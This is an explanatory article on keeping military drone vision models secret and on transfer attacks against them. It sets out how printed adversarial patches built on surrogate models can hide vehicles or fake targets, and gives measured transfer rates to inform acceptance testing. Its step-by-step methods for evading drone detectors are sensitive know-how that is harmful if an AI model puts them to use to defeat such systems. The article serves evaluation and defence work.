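# Model secrecy, captured platforms and transfer attacks on military AI

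## What does it mean to keep a military model secret, and why does it affect testing?

Model secrecy means keeping the inner workings of a neural network from an adversary. In military equipment, the secret is mostly a file of numbers called weights, which the network acquires through training. Together with the architecture (the layout of the network's layers and connections), the weights determine what the network does with any input. Armed forces now install these files in drones, munitions and vehicles that operate within the enemy's reach, so a buyer testing how well a system resists deliberate deception must first decide how much the simulated enemy may know about the model.

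The software company Scaleout describes a drone that recognises missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles using a small onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. Its software belongs to the YOLO family, widely used detectors that draw a box around each object in a picture and give it a confidence score. Ukrainian manufacturers also use small models, trained on small datasets to run on cheap chips, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The model file that has to be kept secret can be very small. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of car detection from the air, uses a YOLO version with three million weights that takes up five megabytes.

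The weights matter to an attacker because of how networks learn. A developer shows the network labelled pictures, scores its mistakes with a loss function, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, meaning the direction and rate at which the error would change if that weight changed a little. Moving all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, over and over, gives the trained network. An attacker with the file can swap the roles. Now the weights stay fixed and the pixels move, in whatever direction raises the error. Wang and colleagues write the attacker's problem roughly like this:

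maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ

Here f is the network, x the picture, y the correct answer, L the loss, δ the change to the picture, and Δ the set of changes the attacker can actually make. Δ is limited against a drone because nobody on the ground can edit the camera's pixels one by one, though a crew can fix a printed sheet to the roof of its truck. Wang and colleagues optimise such a sheet for cars, varying its size, angle, brightness and contrast during optimisation so that the print still works outdoors.

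An adversarial example is a digital or physical input designed to make a model err. For example, a person watching a video may see a truck with an odd pattern on its roof, but the pattern lowers the detector's confidence. Once confidence falls below a threshold, usually 0.50, the software does not report the truck. An attacker without the model's weights cannot compute its gradient directly, so the common alternative is a transfer attack. The attacker designs the pattern on a different model, called the surrogate, and relies on it to fool the target too.

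The drone has to pass an acceptance test before a ministry takes it into service. Much of the test measures ordinary performance, such as how many trucks the drone finds in fog or at dusk. Testing for deception requires testers who play the enemy. The vendor gives them the model's architecture and weights in a white-box test, but withholds the weights in a black-box test, so they have to work from surrogate models, the drone's outputs, or both.

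### A ladder of attacker knowledge

The standard vocabulary comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attackers into white-box, gray-box and black-box. For a drone in the field a finer ladder is more useful:

1. No information. The enemy knows that something is hunting trucks and falls back on netting, paint, decoys and guesswork.
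2. Public information about the task. The enemy knows that the drone picks out trucks in aerial video, and can download a model that does much the same. Intel's *Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Blueprint*, for instance, runs a ready-trained YOLO detector on drone video, and "truck" is among its 80 categories. Such a model can serve as the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the pure transfer attack at this level strictly: full access to the surrogate, and zero queries to the target.
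3. Query access. The enemy can feed inputs to the target and observe what comes out, without reading the weights. Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks that use the model's confidence scores from attacks that use only its final answer, and put the cost of recent methods at typically under 1,000 queries.
4. Known architecture or training data. The enemy can now build a surrogate that closely resembles the target. Military training data can exist in very large collections: Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. Anyone who obtained a copy could train on the same scenes.
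5. Full weights. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, lists this as "Full AI Model Access". The adversary has complete knowledge of the architecture, the parameters and the class ontology, which is the list of things the model can report. The entry adds that the adversary can then design and check attacks offline, where the owner will hardly notice.

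The order is only approximate. An enemy may know the architecture from a brochure but never be able to query the model. An enemy who recovers an intact drone may go straight from the second level to the fifth.

The two reference works also disagree about the highest level of attacker access, which could cause trouble in a contract. NIST's general definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data, and it gives an attacker who has the parameters but not that data as an example of gray-box. Its chapter on deceiving a trained model requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. A drone carries its weights but doesn't need to carry its training images, so its captor would count as gray-box under NIST's general definition but has full access under ATLAS. The ATLAS definition is better for attacks meant to fool the drone, because an attacker needs only the architecture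 and weights to compute gradients. The term "black-box" is also loose, since it covers both an enemy who has never interacted with the target and one who has queried it a thousand times.

### The argument from secrecy

The case for testing without the weights deserves a fair statement. In its strongest form it runs:

1. The weights are secret. On the day of the test no adversary has a copy.
2. They will stay secret for as long as the model is in service.
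3. An attacker without the weights is much weaker than an attacker with them.
4. Therefore a black-box test, provided that competent people run it, measures the real risk.

Researchers have defended most of this. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) call the white-box assumption "unrealistic" and say it has led to defences that lose too much accuracy to be deployed. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks "the most practical" and present white-box analysis as a way to test against the worst case. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND about the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues list "high knowledge requirements" among the reasons why attacks that hide objects pose less risk than the academic literature implies. They add that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective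 ways to hide. But Elie Alhajjar of the Army Cyber Institute, in AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, expects military opponents to have the time and the ability to build these attacks.

The most ambitious support for the third premise is theoretical. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends on both models' decision boundaries, the places in the space of possible inputs where each model's answer flips. An attacker who cannot see the target's parameters therefore cannot predict whether a particular adversarial example will work. The paper concludes that transfer is useless to an attacker who must be certain of success, such as someone who has to get past a model at an airport. A truck crew doesn't need that certainty, because the drone may well hit the truck anyway, so a sheet that works half the time could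 be worth printing. An attacker who cannot predict the result of a single attempt may also still succeed at a high rate over many attempts, and an acceptance test estimates that rate.

Each of the three premises is a factual claim that can be checked. The first depends on the security of the vendor and its suppliers, and on which model the vendor started from. If a developer adapts a public detector to military pictures, an earlier version of the secret model is already on the internet. The second depends on how many drones come down in enemy territory and what a laboratory can read from them. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), for example, reports that Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin module in the wreckage with its object-recognition code unencrypted and readable. Experiments can settle the third, at least for a given model and set of attacks.

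The second premise looks weakest for anything that flies over enemy lines. In civilian research, *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) treats every model on a user's device as white-box and models on a server, where outsiders can only send queries, as black-box. Sitawarin and colleagues write that their own method is "only suitable if model weights can be kept secret", because attackers can reverse-engineer a model that has been handed to users. A drone that carries its own network is more like a user's device than a server, since an enemy who captures it may be able to extract the model.

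If the first two premises hold, a black-box test is the right test, however strong or weak the black-box attacker turns out to be. The third premise determines how much is at stake. If it is false, the two tests would give similar scores, and the choice between them would matter little. If it is true, the more secrecy holds attackers back, the more protection the buyer loses when the model file leaks.

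### Two scores for one model

Sitawarin and colleagues tested one model at several levels of the ladder. The model sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, into ten categories, and the attacks make slight changes across the whole picture. This setup is very different from a sheet on a truck, but the variation in results between levels is still informative.

| What the attacker has | Share of pictures the model still gets right |
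|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% |
| 24 public models as surrogates, strongest of 264 attacks | 88.6% |
| 100 queries to the target | 55.2% |
| 1,000 queries to the target | 8.8% |
| Full weights | 0% |

A buyer who tested only with public surrogates would find the model very robust, but would find no robustness at all when testing with its weights. Both the 88.6% and the 8.8% come from black-box attacks, so a specification that requires only "black-box testing" does little to define the test.

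The gap is this wide because the developers trained the model specifically to resist attacks from public surrogates. Models without such training tend to fail whether or not the attacker has the weights. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 73% of unaltered images correctly. Their attacks cut that to 8% when they had the weights and to 18% when they had neither the architecture nor the training data. They judge both drops large enough to disrupt operations.

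Wang and colleagues tested a case closer to the truck hunter, using drone video of a crowded car park. An ordinary detector, fine-tuned for the site, gave the cars an average confidence of 0.94. A patch designed on the model the developer had started from lowered this to 0.55, and a patch designed with the detector's own weights lowered it to 0.43. The usual threshold is 0.50, so on average the detector passes against the first patch and fails against the second. Individual cars varied widely around both averages, however, and Wang and colleagues gave the attacker without the weights the same training pictures as the defender, which puts that attacker at the fourth level of the ladder. Their own hardened detector scored almost the same under the two kinds of attack, at 0.73 and 0.71.

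A buyer therefore cannot run the black-box test and subtract a standard allowance for lost secrecy. The gap between black-box and white-box results was 10 percentage points for one of these models and almost 90 for another. For a third, measured by confidence, it was close to zero. The gap depends on how the vendor trained the model, and only a test that uses the model's weights can measure it. Even that test gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a different attack may do more damage. In a separate set of street scenes, Wang and colleagues lowered their hardened detector's confidence from 0.62 to 0.48 just by changing details of the white-box attack.

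Vendors have a legitimate reason to prefer the black-box test. Training against white-box attacks usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues, the best such model classified 85.3% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 96.1% for their own model. On the larger ImageNet collection, the figures were 63.0% and 78.6%. A drone built to the stricter standard might miss more unpatched trucks on every sortie, to guard against an attack that may never come. But a vendor who faces only the black-box test has a strong incentive to train against the public surrogates that testers are likely to use. This raises the score with little loss of accuracy, but leaves the product vulnerable to an attacker who has the weights.

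The buyer's whole fleet then has that weakness. MITRE points out in *ATLAS* that an adversary can verify an attack once, on an offline copy, and use it against many devices that run the same model. Shooting down a drone removes only that drone, but a pattern worked out from its weights threatens every other drone that carries the same file.

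## How can an attack fool a model the attacker has never seen?

Researchers have known since 2013 that transfer attacks can work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, trace the finding to Szegedy and colleagues, who worked with small pictures of handwritten digits. They tried adversarial examples made for one network on others, including networks trained on entirely separate pictures. Biggio and colleagues were the first to consider an attacker who knows little about the target and works on a surrogate instead, according to Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

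In 2016 and 2017, Papernot and colleagues used the method against commercial services, attacking models hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind. They queried each service for labels for their surrogate's training pictures, so the attack didn't rely on transfer alone. Liu and colleagues then used large networks trained on ImageNet as surrogates to attack Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service. They knew nothing about its model, training data or list of labels, and they didn't query it to build their surrogates. Most of the pictures they designed to cause any error, rather than a specific one, did so.

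### The attack, step by step

The attacker's problem from the previous section changes in one important way. The target network drops out of it, and surrogates take its place:

maximise (1/K) · Σₖ E_T[ L(fₖ(T(x + δ)), y) ] over all δ in Δ

As before, x is the picture, y the correct answer, δ the change to the picture, Δ the set of changes the attacker can make, and L the loss. The attacker has K surrogates, f₁ to f_K, and Σₖ adds up their results. T is a small random distortion of the picture, such as a slight rotation, and E_T is the average over many such distortions. The attacker solves this on their own computers, and the target f does not appear in the formula. The attack succeeds if f gives a wrong answer for x + δ.

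The attacker first downloads or trains a surrogate model. Training one requires pictures similar to those used to train the target, but not the same ones. Demontis and colleagues trained their surrogates on data that hadn't been used to train the target, and the attacks remained about as strong when they cut that data to a fifth. For *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues wrote a program that collected about two million pictures from Flickr, Google and similar services. They cleaned a subset by hand, discarding about a quarter of it, and trained surrogates on up to 25 classes, including tanks, trailer trucks and warplanes. With about 1,000 training pictures per class, the surrogates classified roughly 80% of new pictures correctly. The team collected its own pictures because nearly all the earlier methods it reviewed had used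 surrogates trained on the target's own data and labels, which makes transfer look easier than it is for a real outsider.

To perturb the picture, the attacker next computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels, moves the picture a small step in that direction, and pulls it back to the nearest allowed picture if the step takes it outside Δ. Demontis and colleagues repeat this until the loss stops rising, typically after about a hundred rounds. A quicker version takes a single step, changing every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss.

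An attack is more likely to transfer if the attacker keeps altering the picture after the surrogate first misclassifies it. Liu and colleagues found that changing pixel brightness by an average of less than 2, on a scale of 0 to 255, was enough to fool the network they had designed the attack on, but such small changes transferred poorly, while changes of about 23 transferred well. The two models' decision boundaries may differ, so a picture that has only just crossed the surrogate's may still be on the correct side of the target's. Pushing the picture further makes it more likely to cross both.

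A perturbation can also overfit by exploiting a quirk of one surrogate that no other network shares. The distortions T are one remedy. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, rotate the picture by up to 3 degrees, shift it by up to 3% of its size, resize it by up to 3%, and add a little noise. Each round averages over ten such variants, so a perturbation that works only at one exact position gains little.

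Using several surrogates is the other remedy. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the surrogates as a sample from all the models that somebody might have trained for the task. Write L_E(z) for the average loss of the attacker's surrogates on an adversarial example z, and L_P(z) for the average over all those possible models. The attacker can compute L_E but really wants L_P to be high. If z* is the best possible adversarial example, the shortfall of the one the attacker found is

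L_P(z*) − L_P(z) ≤ 2 · max |L_P − L_E|

where the maximum runs over all inputs. So the attack transfers well if the surrogates are representative. Yao and colleagues derive three pieces of advice from their theory: use more surrogates, make them more diverse, and use simpler ones if the attack overfits. One term in their bound shrinks with the square root of the number of surrogates, so going from one to four halves it, and halving it again takes sixteen.

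Adding more surrogate networks doesn't help an attack much if they are nearly identical. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) designed attacks on one, three, five or seven networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and saw no clear gain from the larger groups. The surrogates had almost no diversity, and the attacks already worked nearly as well on new networks as on the surrogates, which left little to improve. A more varied group did help in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), which combined four different ordinary networks with a method for making perturbations tolerate shifts in the image. The resulting images fooled most of the specially defended models tested, although they were designed without taking the defences into account.

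The last step is to show the pattern to the target, and a truck crew may get only one try. The crew can rehearse by designing the pattern without one of its models and then testing it on that model. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments this way, using each of five networks in turn as the target.

### A worked example

Suppose the target is a simple model that multiplies each of four inputs by a weight, adds the results, and reports a truck when the total exceeds a threshold. Its weights are w = (3, 2, −2, 1). For a particular truck, the total is 0.7 above the threshold, so the attacker must lower it by at least 0.7 to prevent detection. The attacker can change each input by at most e.

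An attacker who knows w shifts each input by e, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. This reduces the score by 3e + 2e + 2e + 1e = 8e, so the attacker needs an e of about 0.088.

Now suppose the attacker has only a surrogate with weights v = (2, 1, −1, −1). Three of the four weights differ in size from the target's, but this attack uses only the signs, and three of those match. The attacker therefore moves the first three inputs the right way and the fourth the wrong way. The target's score falls by 3e + 2e + 2e − 1e = 6e, so the attacker needs e of about 0.117. Secrecy raises the required change by a third, from about 0.088 to 0.117, and it stops the attack only if the attacker's allowance lies between those values. With a smaller allowance, the attack would fail even if the attacker knew the target's weights.

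A worse surrogate makes secrecy more valuable. Take u = (−1, 2, −1, 2), which has the wrong sign on the most important input:

| Model used to design the attack | Fall in the target's score | e needed to cancel a margin of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself, w = (3, 2, −2, 1) | 8e | 0.088 |
| Surrogate v = (2, 1, −1, −1) | 6e | 0.117 |
| Surrogate u = (−1, 2, −1, 2) | 2e | 0.350 |
| Average of v and u | 8e | 0.088 |

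The last row shows why attackers average surrogates. Each surrogate is wrong about a different input, and both mistakes disappear in the average, (0.5, 1.5, −1, 0.5). The attacker then does as well as if they had stolen the weights. Real surrogates' mistakes won't cancel so neatly, and the surrogates may all share a mistake, which averaging would not remove.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

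The example assumed that most signs would agree. The drone's developer and the attacker have never met, so something else has to make the signs agree in practice. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) describe each model as having its own region of inputs that fool it. An attack transfers where two models' regions overlap, and Cox and Bunzel expect more overlap between more similar models. Several lines of research try to explain why the regions overlap.

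Demontis and colleagues measure it with gradients. For small changes, they show that the rise in the target's loss is approximately

Δℓ ≈ ε · cos θ · ‖∇ℓ‖

Here ε is the maximum total size of the attacker's change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to its input, ‖∇ℓ‖ is the length of that gradient, and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. An attacker with the weights has cos θ = 1. If the two gradients are perpendicular, cos θ = 0 and the attack does nothing. For w and v in the example, cos θ is 0.80, so under this kind of limit an attacker using the surrogate does 80% of the damage they could do with the weights.

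Secrecy affects only the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. The length of the target's gradient depends on the target alone, and a model with long gradients is easy to fool with attacks built on any reasonably aligned surrogate. Anyone who has both models can compute the cosine quickly without running an attack, but the attacker can't, because the calculation requires the target's weights.

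The attacker can still choose a surrogate that is likely to align well with the target. In experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware, Demontis and colleagues found that attacks generally transferred better from simpler surrogates, trained under a penalty on large weights, than from complex ones. The simpler surrogates' loss varies more smoothly, so the attack is less likely to settle on a peak in the loss that exists only in that model. For large modern networks, *Defense That Attacks* found across 36 architectures that attacks transferred significantly better from surrogates hardened by adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples, than from ordinary ones.

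Liu and colleagues' results appear to conflict with this. They computed the same cosine for their five ImageNet networks and found values close to zero. According to the formula, their attacks should hardly have transferred, yet they did. The number of inputs probably explains part of this. A colour picture 640 pixels square contains about 1.2 million numbers. If a linear model gave them all weights of equal size, random noise would typically shift its score by about 1,100e. An attack built on a surrogate with just 55% of the signs right would shift it by about 123,000e, even though the cosine is only 0.1. Liu and colleagues also allowed changes more than ten times as large as those needed to fool their surrogates, which compensates for much of the misalignment. They attribute the transfer to the networks' decision boundaries lying close together even where the gradients point in different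 directions. The formula describes only the first small step away from the original picture, so both findings can be right.

#### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that training produces this overlap because of features in the pictures. They define a feature as any number g(x) computed from a picture x. If y is +1 for a truck and −1 for everything else, a feature is useful when the average of y · g(x) is clearly positive, meaning that g tends to be high for trucks and low for other things. It is non-robust if the changes an attacker is allowed to make can remove or reverse that relationship. A faint texture that people never notice could be an excellent clue to a truck and also very easy to alter. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, including the non-robust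 ones.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used pictures from CIFAR-10. The researchers changed each picture slightly until an ordinary network reported a wrong class, then used that class as its label. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal ones. It classified 63.3% correctly when the wrong labels had been chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%. The new network had therefore learned something true about cats from pictures that look like dogs, and it could only have learned this from the adversarial changes.

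This offers a simple explanation of transfer. If the fragile clues are in the data, separate developers who train on similar data will find the same ones, and an attack that reverses a clue will hurt every network that uses it. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on pictures altered to fool one network, a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. But they also cite work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn a good classifier. Some weaknesses are therefore specific to one model, and secrecy does protect those.

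#### Crowded representations

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more recent explanation, based on the fact that networks often represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions. A common small network, for instance, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. The directions that stand for different concepts then have to overlap, so a change along one also affects others, and an attacker can add up many of these small effects. When Stevinson and colleagues made a network mistake a truck for a car, the perturbation also suppressed "horse" and strengthened "ship", as predicted from the overlaps.

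How a network arranges its concepts depends on which ones tend to occur together in the training data. In toy models with unrelated inputs, each training run produced a different arrangement, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With inputs correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations across all the inputs forced nearly identical arrangements, 98% transferred. Stevinson and colleagues say crowding is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and they present it as an addition to the older explanations. Their transfer rates come only from the toy models. The mechanism may also matter less for a drone that distinguishes only a few kinds of vehicle, at least in the final layer of its network, which has room to keep the classes apart.

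Gupta and colleagues show that an attack can transfer between two networks with different internal representations. Suppose a network computes a · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the picture x and a is the list of weights that turns that representation into an answer. For any invertible matrix Q, we can make a second network by replacing φ(x) with Q⁻¹φ(x) and a with Qᵀa. The internal numbers can all change, but Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the output stays the same. Any change to the picture that fools the first network therefore fools the second. An attack that altered the internal numbers directly would usually fail on the second network, because it depends on how the first network arranges them. A printed sheet on a truck reaches the drone through its camera, so it is an attack on the input, which is the kind that transfers.

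#### Common ancestors

Military developers usually take a public network already trained on a large general collection (pretraining) and train it further on the pictures of interest (fine-tuning). Mamede and colleagues measured how much this kind of shared history affects whether an attack built on one model fools another. They built 60 detectors of deepfakes, which are faces that AI has generated or altered, by combining six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. The backbone is the main body of the network, which turns a picture into internal features. They then tested attacks from every detector on every other, 3,540 pairings for each of two attack methods, and compared pairs that shared one characteristic with pairs that didn't, while holding the others fixed.

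| What surrogate and target share | Added success, AutoAttack | Added success, attack averaged over distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22 points | 13 points |
| Pretraining | 9 points | 21 points |
| Training data | 3 points | 19 points |
| Only the broad type of architecture | 4 points | 7 points |

The figures are percentage points added to the attack success rate. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, fits its perturbations to the exact picture. The other method averages over rotations, shifts and noise, so it is closer to the case of a printed sheet that a drone sees from changing angles. For that method, shared pretraining and shared data raised the success rate more than a shared backbone did. Mamede and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not erase sensitivities inherited from pretraining. They trained each combination only once and didn't test vehicle detectors,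 so the exact numbers may not carry over. But the result suggests that a vendor who keeps the final weights secret but names the public starting model in a brochure gives attackers useful information.

Object detectors show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) attacked four versions of DETR, a transformer-based detector, using street scenes and everyday photographs. Attacks generally transferred well among the four versions and less well to Faster R-CNN, an older design. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), attacks designed on a network from the ResNet family also transferred much better within that family than outside it. In 2016, however, Liu and colleagues found that attacks designed on one ResNet did not reliably work better on another ResNet than attacks designed on a different architecture. All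 five of their networks had learned from the same ImageNet pictures, which may have mattered more than the family.

Hardening can give different models similar weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with ones hardened by adversarial training and found that the hardened ones were sensitive in similar parts of the picture, even when their architectures differed. Ordinary models had almost no such similarity, either with each other or with the hardened ones. Among the hardened models, a basic attack did about as well as one designed to transfer. An attacker who suspects that the drone's model is hardened should therefore use a hardened surrogate. A tester who uses only ordinary surrogates may well overestimate how safe a hardened model is.

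### Hiding a vehicle and faking one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, while a targeted attack has to produce one wrong answer the attacker has chosen. Untargeted attacks transfer to other models much more often. When Liu and colleagues designed untargeted attacks on a single network, the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the pictures. When they designed targeted attacks on a single network, that network gave the chosen label every time, but the others gave it for at most 4% of the pictures.

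To find out why, they mapped how each network labelled altered versions of one photograph of an anemone fish. The versions still labelled as an anemone fish formed a small area around the original, and its border lay in nearly the same place for all five networks. An untargeted attack only has to cross that border, so a direction that takes the picture out of the area for one network usually does so for the rest. Farther out, the networks disagreed about what the picture showed. No map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so changing the picture in the mapped directions could not produce most labels. A targeted attack has to land inside the area for one particular label, and that area may be somewhere else, or much smaller, in a network the attacker cannot see.

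An attacker is more likely to get a chosen wrong label from an unseen model by designing the attack on several surrogate networks. When attacks were designed on four networks, a fifth gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the pictures. Surrogates that closely resemble the target help even more. Gupta and colleagues transferred targeted attacks between near-identical networks, although they allowed large perturbations. So an attacker with the same architecture and training data as the target could plausibly choose which error it makes.

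For a truck crew, hiding from a drone is mostly an untargeted problem, because the crew is safe whether the software classifies the truck as a shed or misses it entirely. But if the drone hunts several kinds of vehicle, a missile launcher mistaken for a radar vehicle is still a target. Its crew needs the software to miss the launcher or mistake it for something that isn't on the drone's target list. This is harder than causing any error but much easier than causing a specific one.

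Making a drone see a missile launcher in a parked lorry, or an ambulance in a missile launcher, requires a targeted attack, because the attacker needs one specific wrong answer. Secret weights seem to protect a drone better against such faked vehicles than against hidden ones, though the evidence comes from classifiers that label whole pictures, and detectors may behave differently. Getting the weights also seems to help an attacker more with faking than with hiding. In the single-surrogate experiments by Liu and colleagues, having the target's own weights raised the success of untargeted attacks from between 61% and 95% to 100%, and that of targeted attacks from 4% or less to 100%. An army that wants to draw expensive munitions onto worthless objects can build plywood decoys without knowing anything about the model. With the weights, it could also try to make its enemy's drones report a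 launcher where a human observer would see only a lorry.

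## How much protection does secrecy give, in measured numbers?

Researchers measure how much secrecy protects a model by attacking it twice, once with access to its weights and once without. In most of these experiments, the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. A limit of 8/255, for example, means that no pixel's brightness may change by more than 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

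Mamede and colleagues made this comparison for all 60 deepfake detectors. For each detector, they used both of their attacks to alter 2,000 pictures of faked faces, within a limit of 8/255, to make the detector classify them as real. They then tested the altered pictures on the other 59 detectors.

| What the attacker has | AutoAttack | Attack averaged over distortions | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
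| The target's weights | 99.8% | 99.96% | |
| One surrogate, averaged over all choices | 7.2% | 19.5% | |
| The best surrogate for each picture, excluding those with the target's backbone or training data | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| The best surrogate for each picture, from all 59 | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |

Attackers who had the target's weights almost always succeeded. An attacker without them who picked one surrogate at random would have fooled the target with only 7% or 20% of the pictures. That gap suggests secrecy is very effective, but the average combines surrogates that resemble the target with others that don't. With AutoAttack, for example, attacks made on surrogates with the target's exact backbone succeeded 21% to 32% of the time.

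Mamede and colleagues therefore added an "oracle", which counts a success for a picture if an altered version from any permitted surrogate fools the target. With all 59 surrogates and both attacks, each picture had 118 altered versions. The average success rate was 96.4%, and even the most resistant detector failed on 63% of its pictures. A stricter oracle excludes any surrogate that has the target's backbone or has seen all of the target's training fakes. With the remaining 30 or 40 surrogates, depending on the target, the success rate was still 64.5%.

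The oracle gives an upper limit, because an attacker has to find out which version works. A truck crew with 60 different printed sheets can't try them all on one approaching drone, but someone who can query the drone's model or has a captured copy could test them. An army could also put different sheets on many trucks and see which trucks survive, though it would learn slowly and lose trucks in the process. In this experiment, then, secrecy mostly stopped attackers from knowing which pattern worked and did little to stop them from making one.

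Mamede and colleagues conclude that hiding a model's details does not establish that it is robust. A low attack success rate may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the target, and the stricter oracle shows that even dissimilar surrogates can together expose most of the target's weaknesses. Some features of the study probably make transfer look easier than it would be against a good military model. The stricter oracle still allowed surrogates with the target's pretraining. None of the detectors was hardened, and many were mediocre. When tested on all types of fakes together, they ranked a fake above a real picture only about 75% of the time on average.

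### What a real outsider knows

Jalwana and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from sharing the target's data and labels. They attacked three ordinary ImageNet networks with patterns designed on surrogates they had trained on their own web pictures. They then repeated the attack with surrogates trained on the targets' data and the same 1,000 classes. The table gives the average fall in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points.

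| Surrogates in the group | Own pictures, 24 classes | Target's data and classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, one ResNet | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Sharing data and classes added 4 to 14 points, so the criticism of earlier work is fair. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. But keeping training data secret gave little protection, since outsiders still did 81% to 93% as much damage as attackers who had it. Outsiders gained far more from building better surrogates. A single surrogate that distinguished only two classes lowered the targets' accuracy by 20.5 points, and four surrogates with 24 classes lowered it by 58.

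Jalwana and colleagues used six classes to test the attacks, four of which were tanks, trailer trucks, police vans and military uniforms, but pictures from the web and ImageNet don't represent what a drone's camera sees.

### Secret models with a public base

A vendor that fine-tunes a public network makes the outsider's job easier. The resulting weights are secret, but they equal the public weights plus a correction. In a linear model like the one in the previous section's worked example, we can calculate what the public part is worth to an attacker. Suppose the correction points in an unrelated direction, at right angles to the public weights, and is r times as long. The cosine between the public and secret weights is then

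cos θ = 1/√(1 + r²)

If the correction is 0.3 times as long as the original weights (r = 0.3), the cosine is 0.96. Under a limit on the total change to the input, an attacker who uses the public weights then does 96% of the damage possible with the secret weights. Even if the correction is as long as the original weights, the attacker does 71% of that damage. Deep networks are not linear, and fine-tuning can change some layers much more than others, so these numbers only illustrate why a modest correction gives so little protection.

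The attacker would download the same public network, add a last layer, and train it on their own pictures of trucks. This surrogate shares the target's backbone and pretraining, and perhaps some of its training pictures, the characteristics that raised transfer most in the deepfake study. The attacker may not even need the extra training. Mamede and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks designed on a public pretrained network still worked against models that others had built from it.

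In the car-park experiment by Wang and colleagues, the patch designed on the public starting model lowered the detector's confidence about three-quarters as much as the patch designed with the detector's own weights. Keeping those weights secret therefore prevented only about a quarter of the damage. A vendor could avoid this by pretraining privately, but that requires a very large collection of pictures. Starting from a hardened public base would be cheaper, and Mamede and colleagues suggest testing whether it would help.

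### Object detectors

Detectors like those on drones have to locate objects as well as name them, so researchers score them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or puts the box in the wrong place. Nazeri and colleagues attacked their four versions of the detector DETR on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The four scored between 0.42 and 0.45 without an attack, and about 0.09 under a ten-step attack that used their weights.

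They measured transfer as the target's loss of precision divided by that of the surrogate, the model used to design the attack. Between versions of DETR, this attack transferred at 94% to 109%, and a figure above 100% means the target lost more precision than the surrogate. An owner who revealed that the drone used DETR and kept only the version and weights secret would have gained almost no protection. On Faster R-CNN, the older design, the same attack had only about half its original effect.

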